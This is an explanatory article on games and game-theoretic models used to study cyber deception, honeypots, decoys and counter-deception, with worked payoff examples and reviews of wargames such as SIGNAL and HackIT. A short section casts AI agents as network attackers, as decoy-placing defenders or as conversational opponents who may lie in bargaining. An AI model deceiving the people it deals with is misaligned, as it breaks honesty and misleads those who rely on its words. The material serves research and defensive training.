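# Games for studying deception, counter-deception and cyberwarfare

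## What these games are and what they are used for

Games for studying deception, counter-deception and cyberwarfare are contests with rules and a score in which at least one player gains by misleading another. Researchers, armed forces and technology companies build them because real conflict over computer networks is hard to observe. Victims keep intrusions secret, serious attacks between states are rare, and the surviving records seldom show what either side believed. A game's designer knows which information was false, can log every move, and can rerun the same situation with one thing changed.

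*Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game* (Katakwar, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a very simple game. The player is an attacker trying to reach a protected target, and sees six buttons, each standing for a web server. Three servers are real and three are traps, usually called honeypots. The software plays the defender, who protects the target, and randomly chooses which servers are real in each round. The player may first probe three servers by clicking on them, and after each click the screen labels that server "regular" or "honeypot". The player then attacks one server or declines to attack. Attacking a real server earns 10 points and attacking a honeypot loses 10. Probing a real server earns 5 points and probing a honeypot loses 5, but the game calculates the score only after the attack.

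The game lasts 29 rounds, and in 14 of them every label is the opposite of the truth. Players know that they may be deceived, but not in which rounds.

The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) includes experiments like this one, with ordinary people clicking buttons, because they keep the main parts of game theory: opposing players, strategies and payoffs. It acknowledges that a strict game theorist may object that they are not games in the mathematical sense.

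### Deception, secrecy and error

Deception is an act meant to make an opponent believe something false, or stay uncertain, so that the opponent acts to the deceiver's advantage. Most published definitions include the false belief but differ in their details. Rowe's *Cyber Deception* (2022) describes deliberately giving "someone or something" a false belief, so the target can be software. *Key Terms* (2022), the glossary of the American research organisation MITRE, adds that the target must behave in a way that benefits the deceiver. This requirement matters in games because a false belief can affect the score only if it changes someone's move.

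Secrecy differs from deception. A defender who encrypts a file withholds information, which MITRE calls denial, but the attacker knows there is something to read. A defender who plants a fake file gives the attacker something to misread. The line is not always clear. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) adopts a philosophical definition under which deliberately preventing someone from acquiring a true belief is already deception, which would include much secrecy. It also borrows an older military distinction between "hiding the real" and "showing the false". A defender can do the first by means of the second, for instance by making a valuable server look like a trap. For a designer, the practical question is probably whether the defender arranged anything for the attacker to see, because if not, the game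 is testing secrecy.

Deception can also work against an opponent who believes nothing false. MITRE distinguishes deception that misleads the target by making one wrong alternative look attractive from deception that creates ambiguity by surrounding the target with plausible alternatives, so that it spends effort on all of them. An attacker who knows that half the servers are traps, but not which half, faces the second kind.

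Error differs from deception in that no one intends to mislead. *Functional Analysis of Human Deception* discusses a father who sincerely but wrongly tells his son that the son's keys are on the desk. The son ends up with a false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether the father "deceived" him in some dictionary sense, but he was not trying to and had nothing to gain. Similar accidents are common in networks, such as an old server that looks abandoned but is still in use. An attacker who passes over a real machine may have been deceived or may have made a mistake, and the game's log can look identical in both cases.

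Counter-deception is detecting an opponent's deception and then discounting it, avoiding it or turning it against the deceiver. The idea comes from intelligence work. *Countering Strategic Deception* (Harris, 1973) described a capability to "detect, neutralize and undermine" foreign deception. MITRE says the target should also work out what the deceiver wants it to believe, and from that what the deceiver wants it to do.

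The six-server game allows little of this because the player cannot check a label. The game in *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker ways to look for fakes. It runs on a platform called HackIT and has 40 machines, 20 of them fake. The player types commands, roughly as an intruder would, to scan machines, break into them and steal a file of card PINs. One command returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a machine is to be deceptive, but it uses about ten seconds of the player's hour and is only 50% reliable. Other commands reveal indirect clues. In its default settings, a fake machine has a connection delay of 1 millisecond, compared with 0.2 for a real one, runs two processes instead of ten, and contains mostly empty or inaccessible folders. A player who becomes suspicious after breaking in can leave without the file. On a fake machine, the player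 loses 30 points for leaving and 100 for taking the file.

The defender can counter each of these checks. In one version of the game, the fake machines copy the delay, processes and folders of real ones. In another, the defender also makes real machines look fake, so the clues mislead the attacker about both kinds.

### Decoys, honeypots and honeytokens

A decoy is a fake asset, such as a machine, file, account or service, that a defender plants for an intruder to find. A honeypot is a decoy machine or service that records whoever interacts with it. A honeytoken, also called a canary, is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password, whose use raises an alert. Sources use these terms differently. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021), for example, uses "decoy" for crude fake systems deployed in large numbers to confuse an attacker's first look around,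 and "honeypot" for richer ones that hold the attacker's interest later. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre instead sorts them by purpose, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*. Tripwires, which include honeytokens, reveal that an intruder is present, and honeypots let the defender watch how the intruder works.

A honeypot has no legitimate function, so nobody doing their job has a reason to connect to it. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, concludes that any connection is probably hostile. On an ordinary server, a hostile visit is hard to pick out from thousands of legitimate ones. Spitzner illustrates the advantage with a system that produces ten alerts a day instead of 10,000. However, a honeypot captures nothing about an attacker who never interacts with it.

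Honeytokens apply the same idea to data. An article from the security company Symantec (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a fake patient record to its database under the name John F. Kennedy. No doctor needs the record, so an employee who opens it is most likely browsing where they should not. Similarly, a hospital or company can plant a fake login in an executive's mailbox, and anyone who tries it has been reading the executive's mail. The article cautions that a person who opens a planted document may be a thief or a confused employee, and that other evidence is needed to tell which.

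Contact with a decoy is therefore strong evidence of an attack, though not proof. Most games leave out employees who might touch a decoy by mistake, so every contact comes from the attacker. The defender still can't tell whether the attacker thought the decoy was real or suspected it and wanted to check. Attackers have reason to check because, as Rowe points out, they know honeypots record their methods and are hard to use as a base for further attacks. This is also why a honeypot works better when the defender disguises it.

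### From one network to a conflict between states

In this field, "cyberwarfare" can mean anything from an intrusion into a single organisation's network by a thief, spy or saboteur to cyberattacks by states on one another, alone or alongside diplomacy and armed force. The incidents that Pawlick and colleagues cite as motivation span much of that range: more than 4,000 publicised data breaches between 2005 and 2015 and, in the same decade, the infiltration of Ukraine's power grid, Iranian nuclear centrifuges and a dam north of New York.

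Rowe argues that nearly all malicious activity on computers needs some deception, because computers run only authorised code and an intruder must pass for authorised. A common example is a phishing e-mail, which impersonates a trusted sender to obtain a password. He adds that cyberspace lacks many of the clues that expose lies elsewhere, since it is difficult to confirm who is on the other end of a connection and anyone with access can alter data without leaving a trace. As a result, a company may not notice that a password has been stolen, and a government may not know which state, if any, has cut off its electricity.

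Games at one end record typed commands, while those at the other record the decisions of people playing ministers and generals. Findings from one kind do not necessarily apply to the other. For example, the fact that attackers fall for a fake server is no evidence of how a cabinet would interpret an ambiguous attack on a power grid.

### Research, training and evaluation

People run these games for three purposes. A research game tests a hypothesis. Katakwar and colleagues wanted to know whether the size of a network affects how attackers behave, so they ran their game with two, six and twelve servers and made half of them traps each time. They expected players to hold back more often in the smallest network, where it is easier to remember which server turned out to be which. (The number of probes grew along with the network, so strictly speaking the comparison is of both together.)

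A training game is meant to improve the player. Many such games take place on a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs a yearly exercise called Locked Shields, in which national teams defend systems against live attacks within a fictional scenario. A cyber range is easy to confuse with what MITRE's *Deceive* calls a decoy environment, a set of hosts and networks that exists to deceive an attacker, because both are artificial networks. Participants in an exercise know that the network is artificial, but an intruder in a decoy environment should not.

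Evaluation means measuring the skill of a human or AI player. Employers assess job candidates with capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors hunt for strings of text hidden in deliberately vulnerable systems, and AI researchers have borrowed the format. It has become less clear whether a score reflects the skill of the person or the AI. The 2026 qualifier for the contest at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, barred teams that were mainly autonomous and required the others to declare how much they relied on AI.

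A game that suits one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another. One example is the six-server game, in which half the servers are real and the labels are true in 15 of 29 rounds. A server labeled "regular" is real with probability 15/29, or about 52%, compared with 50% for a server picked at random. More probes do not help, because the labels in a round are either all true or all false, and with three servers of each kind the two cases look the same to the player.

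This is useful for research because no player can work out the deception, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from one of them having cleverer players. But it makes the game nearly useless for training. Trainees need practice in telling good evidence from bad, and this game offers almost none. Katakwar and colleagues note that the unreliable feedback may prevent players from learning over the rounds. The game would also be a poor way to evaluate players. If only the points for attacks are counted, a player who acted on the labels in every round would win 15 times, lose 14 times and finish 10 points ahead. A player who ignored the labels and attacked at random would beat that total in more than a third of games. HackIT is more likely to reward skill, because its fake machines are left in their default settings, which gives real clues to a player who knows where to look.

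Rowe thinks modeling deception as a game is often useful, because both sides deceive and because a designer can simulate the game many times to average out the luck and find out when an elaborate ruse isn't worth using. But he also thinks most real attackers never notice the details of a complicated deception, so this kind of analysis is only occasionally useful. This problem seems most serious for games of intricate bluff and counter-bluff, and less so for a simple honeytoken, which works if an attacker just picks it up.

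### AI agents as players

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act over many steps. The model receives a text description of the task and produces an action, for example a command to scan a network. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the output to the text for the model's next step. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a set limit. Older papers often use "autonomous agent" to mean a program that learns to play one game by trial and error from a numerical reward. The simulator in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* was designed for that kind of program.

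An AI agent can play any of three roles in these games, including attacker and defender. As an attacker, it does what the human player does in HackIT: it scans, breaks in, searches for the target and may or may not suspect that some of what it finds is fake. As a defender, it decides which decoys to plant and when to change them. Work on automating the defender's role predates language-model agents. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes research towards deception that adapts to the attacker's actions, and warns that human defenders may come to rely too heavily on such a system.

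In the third role, the agent is a conversational opponent, and the game may not involve a computer network at all. The agent bargains, makes promises, accuses other players or denies accusations, and the other players, human or AI, have to decide what to believe. Language models often state falsehoods by mistake, so a false statement in the transcript does not show that the agent was deceiving anyone. To identify deception, the designer also has to know what information the agent had when it made the statement and what it stood to gain from being believed.

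## Choosing the question and the form of the game

Before building a game, a researcher can try modelling the conflict mathematically or studying records of past ones. In *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (2020), Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that neither works for many conflicts, because these conflicts have too many interacting parts to model from first principles and too few recorded cases to learn from.

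Complexity is a problem for game-theoretic models. They require assumptions about what each side knows and wants, and most models of nuclear deterrence have two players and a single round to keep the mathematics manageable. Adding a third player or some hidden information can make a model take too long for a computer to solve. Cyber conflict often has both, because several parties could be responsible for an attack and the victim may not know which.

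Useful records of past conflicts are scarce. Nuclear crises are rare, and new weapons may make past crises a poor guide. Cyberattacks between states are more common. *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* (Letchford, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a dataset of 266 incidents, but notes that data on past conflicts mostly cover outcomes, not decisions. The gap is probably widest for deception, since victims can't report deceptions they never notice.

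### What an experimental wargame produces

Researchers run an experimental wargame many times under controlled conditions to test a hypothesis. In the more common seminar wargame, teams representing states discuss a scenario and describe what they would do, and an adjudicator decides what happens next. The teams can try anything they think of, but two runs may turn out differently just because the adjudicator ruled differently. Reddie (2024) lists other problems with traditional wargames, including sponsor bias, data that organisers collect only incidentally, and designs that they treat as intellectual property.

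In an experimental wargame, fixed rules replace the adjudicator and the game records every move. Researchers randomly assign players to either the full game or a control version that lacks only the feature under study. If the two groups behave differently, the feature is the likely cause.

Sandia's first game of this kind, SIGNAL, has three fictional countries, two of them with nuclear weapons. In each round, players openly prepare actions they need not carry out, so they can threaten and bluff. The researchers wanted to know whether players use nuclear weapons more often when their arsenals include weapons with smaller, "tailored" effects. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports 210 games without the tailored weapons and 216 games in which both nuclear powers had them. Nuclear use was slightly more frequent with the tailored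 weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The weapons may still make a difference. If a behaviour occurs in about half the games, a comparison of this size will usually detect a change of 14 percentage points, but it could easily miss a change of five. Reinhardt and colleagues also suggest that the players' equal strength may have hidden an effect.

The data from such a game record what players did in the game, not what happens in real conflicts. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that the aim is to find out how behaviour changes when one condition changes, not to predict behaviour. They argue that players don't need to act as they would in real life, because both groups are playing the same game. That is enough to show that the feature caused the difference within the game, but a claim about governments also requires that real officials would respond to the feature in a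 similar way. For example, players who launch a nuclear weapon risk only losing a game, which might make them all so willing to launch that the type of weapon hardly affects their decision.

It is also unclear whether ordinary players behave like experts. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as something to test, and cite studies in which both groups show biases, though possibly different ones. They also propose using game data to calibrate computer simulations of conflict. If the data come from ordinary players, it is just as unclear whether the simulations reflect how experts behave.

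### From an interest to a testable question

Sandia's project on cyber deterrence, Tracing House, is a good example of narrowing a question. It began with a broad debate about whether a state can deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, particularly with cyber weapons. A state that reveals what its cyber weapon can do helps its rival defend against it or copy it, but the rival may not believe a state that reveals nothing.

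Letchford and colleagues studied how often players make threats and how often those threats fail, depending on whether the threat is cyber or conventional and whether it is vague or specific. "Attack you with my cyber capabilities" is a vague threat, while a specific one names ransomware as the weapon and the economy as the target. The simplest comparison holds the type of weapon fixed and gives some players only vague threats and others only specific ones.

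The team also wrote down in advance what each possible result would mean. If players with specific threats make fewer threats, they are probably reluctant to reveal their capabilities, as the theory predicts. If they make more, the theory is wrong about the direction of the effect. If there is no difference, either the dilemma doesn't exist or the game failed to capture it. The team then designed the rules of the game, Tantalus, to fit the question.

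The question "Does deception work?" also needs to be narrowed. A deception could work by wasting an attacker's time, revealing the attacker's methods or scaring the attacker away. These goals can conflict, because an attacker who leaves at once reveals very little. Researchers could instead use HackIT, the game with 20 real and 20 fake machines, to test whether players are more likely to steal the file from a fake machine if the fakes copy the connection delay, processes and folders of real ones.

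- **Varied factor:** whether the fake machines copy these features.
- **Outcome:** the share of players who take a file from a fake machine.
- **Comparison:** players who face the same network with the fakes in their default settings.

Here too, a result of no difference could mean either that disguise doesn't matter or that the players never ran the commands that reveal the clues. The designer can tell these apart only if the game logs those commands, so it helps to think through the possible results before building anything.

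The question also determines roughly how many players the designer needs. Suppose half of the players in the control condition take a file from a fake machine. By the usual statistical standards, the designer needs about 90 players in each condition for a good chance of detecting a rise to 70%, and more than 1,500 in each for a rise to 55%.

### Choosing a form

The number of plays a study needs rules out some forms of game. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that seminar wargames with elite players take a lot of time and resources, and *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2019) adds that they need a large staff and long preparation. At the other extreme, a simulator such as CyberBattleSim lets programs play thousands of games unattended. The costs and numbers below are rough estimates, except the counts for SIGNAL.

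| Form | Cost per play | Plays obtainable | Realism | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper questionnaire | Minutes of one person's time | Hundreds or more | Low; people respond to a described situation | How each side adapts to the other's moves |
| Board game | An hour or more for a group, plus a host | Tens; SIGNAL's board version produced 44 at four events | Low for technology, moderate for bargaining | Technical skill |
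| Abstract online game | Low once the software exists | Hundreds; SIGNAL's comparison used 426 | Low; a click stands for a whole operation | Technical skill and face-to-face persuasion |
| Simulated network | Almost nothing with programs, an hour or so with people | Thousands with programs, tens or hundreds with people | Moderate; machines and commands are simplified | Anything the simulator omits, and human suspicion if only programs play |
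| Cyber range with real tools | High; skilled players for hours or days, and staff to reset the network | Tens, occasionally over a hundred | High for technical work | Decisions by governments, and campaigns that last months |
| Crisis wargame | Very high; senior players and a large staff | Usually a handful | High for discussion, low for technical work | The effect of one factor, unless organisers repeat it many times |

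"Realism" in the table depends on what the designer wants to study. A questionnaire such as Honeyquest can test whether a decoy looks tempting, because participants only have to look at it and choose. But to see what an attacker does after hours of failed attempts, a designer needs something like the Tularosa study, in which professional red teamers (people hired to attack systems with the owners' permission) used real tools on a network.

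A project can also combine several forms. Reinhardt and colleagues describe four versions of SIGNAL: a discussion exercise for elite players, a board game for knowledgeable ones, an online game for anyone and a questionnaire. The discussion exercise explored the scenario and the players' concerns, and the questionnaire served as a comparison without interaction. The online version produced better records than the 44 board games, in which players wrote their own moves on worksheets that the researchers later had to encode.

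### Protection and Deception

Some games in this field exist mainly to teach. *Protection and Deception* (Zahir, Pak and colleagues, 2015) presents a two-player board game for people with no technical background. Each player builds a small network from eight computers, four routers and a set of links and connecting points. A grid between the two networks represents the public internet. Each player secretly chooses one computer to hold "critical information", and the first to find and destroy the other's critical computer wins.

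The other seven computers each receive an attack card and a defence card. On a turn, a player either places a ring on one of these computers to launch an attack from it, or moves an existing attack one step. The opponent sees the ring but not which attack it represents. When the attack reaches a computer and strikes, both it and the computer's defence card become visible. If the defence blocks that kind of attack, the attack is destroyed, though the player can launch it again later from the computer it came from. Otherwise the computer is destroyed. For example, one defence card stops a worm, which spreads by copying itself, but not a virus.

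Players mostly practise concealment. Zahir and colleagues describe a layout with two clusters of computers that forces attackers through several defended machines before they reach the critical one. This layout protects the critical machine well but makes its location easier to guess. A flatter layout gives less protection but fewer clues to the location. A player could deceive the opponent by building the strong cluster around an ordinary computer and hiding the critical one elsewhere. The opponent can respond by scouting with a weak attack, but then needs more turns to launch another.

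The paper reports "increased cyber literacy", but the evidence is thin. The first tests involved four children at a community centre in Manhattan. Two high school students and a group of mostly college students also played. Zahir and colleagues considered surveying players before and after the game, which would have allowed statistical analysis, but chose informal questions and observation to avoid discouraging the students. A 20-year-old medical student reported learning how worms work and what a masquerading attack is. A 17-year-old realised that a denial-of-service attack had once kept him off the PlayStation network. A ten-year-old forgot which cards he had put on which computers, and players of all ages found the instructions complex.

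These comments suggest that some players picked up vocabulary. They don't show how much players knew before, whether they remembered it a week later, or whether a short lesson would have taught them as much. Nobody tested whether players became better at deceiving or at spotting deception.

### CyberWar: 2025

CyberWar: 2025 gives players more to do with deception. Long and Mulch designed it as a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, for military staff with little experience of cyber operations (*Interactive Wargaming CyberWar*, 2017). Up to six players compete on a hexagonal board of 48 servers. Each player has a base on the outer edge and tries to control the most servers by the end, or the group can play until someone controls the whole board.

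All players submit their orders at the same time, then the software works out the results and updates the board. Each round, a player earns one point for each server they control that is linked to their base. Players use points to take actions or to research stronger ones, and unused points disappear. In the first round, a player has three points and might use two to capture two servers and the third for research. Those servers provide two points for the next round, which the player can use to capture two more, and so on.

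The game has nine actions, three each for defence, attack and exploitation (spying on or secretly using someone else's machines). A simulated roll of a 100-sided die decides contested actions. If a server of strength four attacks one of strength three, the attacker succeeds on a roll of 43 or more, a 58% chance.

Two of the actions are deceptive:

- **Exploit** gives a player secret access to an opponent's server. The opponent still appears to control it, but the intruder also earns a point from it every round.
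- **Manipulate** captures a server and makes the capture look like the work of another player, whom the attacker chooses. The victim may then retaliate against the wrong person.

The victim can investigate with Scan, which reveals secret access to a single server but does not expose a false attribution, or with Analyze, which checks all of the player's servers and exposes both. Expel removes intruders, and a player can use it without investigating first. Each of these actions uses up points, so players have to decide which suspicions to act on. However, defenders can't plant decoys. The software version also has no chat, so players can't lie to one another in words, as they could by passing notes in the tabletop version.

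Long and Mulch tested the game with fellow students over several months but did not document the sessions. They surveyed players about their experience and how to improve the game. They observed that players were comfortable with the rules after about five rounds, which shows that people can learn to play it, but they leave its value for teaching cyber operations to future research. Route Fifty's *A game to bridge the cyber training gap* reports that the school has used the game in its cybersecurity courses, but gives no results.

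A fairly simple study could fill this gap. One class would play the game while a similar class spent the same time on an ordinary lesson, and both would take the same test before and after. To test counter-deception, the questions could describe an unfamiliar attack with misleading evidence and ask who was responsible.

### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to draw research conclusions from a teaching game. Long and Mulch deliberately made exploitation the dominant strategy in their game. An exploited server rewards the intruder even while its owner still controls it, and opponents have to spend points to discover the intrusion. Long and Mulch report that players who relied on exploitation were largely successful, and say that this supports their argument about how useful exploitation is in cyber strategy. But the players' success shows that the rules worked as intended, and is hardly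 evidence about real networks.

The need for a fair contest causes a similar problem in Protection and Deception. Zahir and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated attacks for each possible number of blocking defences to find the numbers at which a worm and a virus would each destroy about 2.5 computers. This balance helps keep the game interesting, but it also means the results can't show which attack is more dangerous in reality.

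Another mistake is to choose the most realistic form available and end up with too few plays. Suppose a team can afford ten crisis wargames, five with a deceptive message and five without, and the players escalate in four of the first group and one of the second. Although this difference looks large, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five if the message made no difference.

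Researchers can still use ten such games to learn which options experienced players consider and what confuses them. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend alternating between traditional and experimental wargames. A team might start with a few realistic games to identify a factor worth testing, then vary that factor in a simpler game that hundreds of people can play.

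## Writing deception and counter-deception into the rules and the score

The designer of a deception game has to decide what each player knows at the start, who moves first, what players can fake and what they must give up to fake it. These choices determine what a sensible player should do, and therefore which behaviour counts as a mistake.

In a small example, an attacker finds a host (a machine on a network) that is a decoy with probability q. The attacker gains 10 points for attacking a real host, loses 5 for attacking a decoy, and gets 0 for leaving. The defender's score is the negative of the attacker's. The attacker knows q but can't tell real hosts from decoys.

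If an attacker gains 10 points for attacking a real host and loses 5 for attacking a decoy, and a fraction q of the hosts are decoys, an attack is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 5 × q, or 10 − 15q, on average. This is positive as long as q is below 2/3. If half the hosts are decoys, an attack is worth 2.5 points, so the attacker should go ahead. The many attacks on decoys in the log of such a game would therefore not be errors.

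The threshold depends on the scores. In the six-server game, a random attack is worth zero on average, the same as declining. That may suit a study of what leads people to attack or decline, but the decision to attack is weak evidence of whether they weighed the odds correctly.

### Signalling games: what the attacker can infer

In a signalling game, an informed player (the sender) sends a message, and an uninformed player (the receiver) acts on the belief it forms from that message. Here the sender is the defender, who knows whether a host is real and chooses how to present it, and the receiver is the attacker, who decides whether to attack. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), the message is whether a machine shows high or low "liveness".

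Researchers usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone. The attacker's beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule, starting from q and adjusting for how often real hosts and decoys send the observed message.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, distinguish three kinds of equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, real hosts and decoys send opposite messages, so the attacker knows which is which. In a pooling equilibrium, both send the same messages equally often, so the attacker learns nothing from them. In a partially separating equilibrium, they send the messages at different frequencies, so the attacker learns something but remains unsure.

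Suppose the defender in the example labels every host honestly and half the hosts are decoys. The attacker hits only the real ones and averages 5 points per host. But the defender could do better by labelling a decoy "real", so it has a reason to stop labelling honestly. Pawlick and colleagues show that no separating equilibrium exists when sending a message takes no points from the sender and the two sides want opposite things. With pooling, the attacker ignores the labels and is back to 2.5 points. The six-server game is very close to pooling because its labels reveal almost nothing.

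The result changes if disguises have a cost. The earlier survey by Pawlick and colleagues describes Çeker and colleagues' model of denial-of-service attacks, in which the defender incurs a cost for disguising a machine and separating equilibria appear for some values of the costs and rewards. In the example, if the attacker trusts the labels, the defender gains 5 points by passing off a decoy as real and saves 10 by passing off a real host as a decoy. If the first disguise costs more than 5 points and the second more than 10, the defender disguises nothing and the attacker can safely trust the labels. A designer who wants to test whether people are too trusting therefore has to set the costs low enough that trust would be a mistake.

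A signalling game fits best when the attacker knows decoys may be present, has some idea how common they are, and must interpret something the defender shows.

### Stackelberg games: when the defender commits first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a move, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. The defender is usually the leader, because a network exists before the intruder arrives. Researchers solve the game backwards by working out the attacker's best response to each possible set-up, then choosing the set-up that leaves the defender best off.

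Suppose the defender has ten real hosts and loses 0.5 points for each decoy it adds, and the attacker can attack one host. With no decoys, the defender loses 10 points. With 20 decoys, q reaches 2/3 and the attacker no longer gains by attacking, but the defender still loses 10 points for adding the decoys. The defender does best with seven decoys, losing 3.5 points for adding them and another 3.8 on average from the attack, or about 7.3 in total. It therefore does better to accept an attack than to add enough decoys to deter one.

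The follower sees the leader's policy but not every detail. In a chapter of *Cyber Warfare* (Jajodia, Shakarian and colleagues, 2015), Kiekintveld, Lisý and Píbil describe a defender who makes decoys by copying existing machines. The attacker knows which machines the defender has copied but can't tell the originals from the copies. This assumption is appealing partly because it is generous to the attacker. Pawlick and colleagues point out in their survey that a defence designed for an attacker who knows the strategy doesn't fail when someone leaks that strategy.

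The defender's best set-up can be fragile, though. In *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015), the attacker gains 15 points for attacking a normal system and loses 22 for attacking a honeypot. The defender loses 10 when an attacker compromises a normal system, gains 1 when a normal system survives and gains 5 from watching an attack on a honeypot. The attacker stays away once honeypots make up a little over 40% of the network. Since the defender prefers normal systems that survive to honeypots that nobody attacks, it should use just enough honeypots to pass that point. But at 41% honeypots, an attack would lose the attacker only about 0.2 points on average and the defender more than 4. Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious attacker might accept that loss to harm the defender.

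A simultaneous game fits better when neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, a network has two real machines, worth 4 and 3 points, and the defender adds a honeypot that can appear to have any value. A honeypot that appears to be worth 5 would attract a naive attacker, but a more careful one might think it too good to be true and attack the machine worth 4. Under their assumptions, the defender should make the honeypot look like a 4, and the attacker should pick among the three machines at random.

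A Stackelberg game suits a defender who must keep one set-up while attackers study it. It is less suitable if the defender can move decoys during the attack, because then neither side really commits first.

### Adding a probe, and a defence against it

Suppose the attacker can now check a host by giving up 1 point to use a probe. The probe flags 80% of decoys and, by mistake, 10% of real hosts. Half the hosts are still decoys.

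An attacker who probes and then attacks only unflagged hosts hits a real one 45% of the time, which adds 4.5 points on average, and a decoy 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.5. The average score is 4.0 points, or 3.0 after the 1-point deduction for probing. Attacking without a probe averages 2.5 points, so the attacker does better by probing.

Probing helps the attacker only when between 40% and 80% of hosts are decoys. Below that range, the attacker does better to attack without probing, and above it, to leave. Within the range, a probe can undo deterrence. At 70% decoys, for example, an attacker without a probe should stay away, while one with a probe can expect to earn 1 point.

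The defender can respond by making real hosts look fake, as in one version of HackIT. Suppose the probe now flags 60% of real hosts and still flags 80% of decoys. A flagged host is a decoy with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%. This is below the 2/3 threshold, so the attacker should attack flagged hosts too. The probe then has no effect on the attacker's decision, so there is no reason to buy it, and the attacker's best result is again 2.5 points.

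The defender doesn't have to go as far as 60%, because once the probe flags more than 20% of real hosts, the attacker gains less from it than the 1 point it takes to use. Above 40%, the attacker should ignore the flags even if the probe takes no points. If the attacker's 1 point for the probe doesn't go to the defender, the disguise reduces the defender's average loss from 4.0 to 2.5 points per host, so it is worth up to 1.5 points per host.

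Pawlick and Zhu add a similar detector to their honeypot game, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. When half the network is honeypots, the attacker stays out without the detector but attacks with it, and the defender's expected score falls from 0.5 to about −2. But when roughly 30% to 40% of the network is honeypots, both sides do better with the detector than without it. A likely reason is that false alarms keep the attacker away from some normal systems, which are worth much more to the defender than a chance to watch an attack. In the example with opposite payoffs, the defender can't benefit from the probe in any network where the attacker would choose to buy it. A designer who makes the defender's score the reverse of the attacker's for simplicity may therefore rule out some of the more interesting results.

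Pawlick and Zhu also find that with an imperfect detector, the game may have no equilibrium in which both sides play predictably. When 60% of systems are normal, at least one side would gain by changing its strategy whatever fixed strategies the two choose, so they have to randomise. A designer who sees players switching back and forth in such a game shouldn't assume they are confused.

### Hypergames: when the players see different games

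The attacker that stopped buying the probe knew that the defender had disguised the real hosts. An attacker that doesn't know this still believes the probe flags only 10% of real hosts, so it spends 1 point on the probe, attacks only unflagged hosts and expects to earn 3.0. It earns 0.5 because most real hosts are now flagged.

| Situation, with half the hosts decoys | What the attacker does | Attacker's average | Defender's average |
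|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | Attacks every host | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Probe, no disguise | Attacks unflagged hosts | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| Probe, disguise the attacker knows about | Skips the probe and attacks every host | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Probe, disguise the attacker doesn't know about | Attacks unflagged hosts | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The last row describes a hypergame, in which the players have different views of what game they are playing. According to *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), they can disagree about who is playing, what moves are available or what each side wants. A player may be unaware of an element that exists or imagine one that doesn't. The survey gives the example of a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors is allowed. It compares this to a well-known hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940, when French commanders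 largely dismissed the possibility of a major German attack through the Ardennes.

Hypergames have levels. At the first level, each player acts on its own view and doesn't realise that the other's is different. At the second, at least one player realises this, as when a defender knows that the attacker has never heard of decoys. At the third, a player also considers what the opponent believes about other players' views. For example, an intruder might notice a honeypot, guess that the defender thinks the intruder is fooled, and type misleading commands for the defender to record. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three levels, partly because people seldom reason further.

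*Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* describes Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' model of decoys, which consists of the true game and a separate version of it for each player. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020) represents an attack as a path through a graph. The attacker and defender see the same graph but label its points differently, so a path that ends in a honeypot can look like a success to the attacker.

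A hypergame is a suitable model when players don't know that deception is possible or what form it takes. The choice of model therefore depends partly on what players learn from the instructions. If the instructions mention decoys and give their proportion, a signalling or Stackelberg game is reasonable. If they don't mention decoys, players may act as if q were zero. With 80% decoys, such a player expects 10 points from an attack but loses 2 on average, while an informed player leaves. Comparing informed and uninformed players measures the effect of knowing about the decoys separately from the effect of the decoys themselves.

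Hypergame analysis also usually ranks outcomes instead of assigning points to them. That can help in a crisis game, where a designer may be confident that a government prefers a ceasefire to a blackout but can't say by how much. But a ranking alone doesn't yield a threshold like 2/3, so a player can't use it to decide how much risk to accept.

### Scoring how well players detect deception

Points are a poor measure of detection skill because a player can win by luck, or by attacking everything in a network with few decoys. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favor one answer.

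The hit rate is the share of decoys that a player or probe identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real hosts it mistakes for decoys. Neither means much alone, since a player who calls every host a decoy has a hit rate of 100%.

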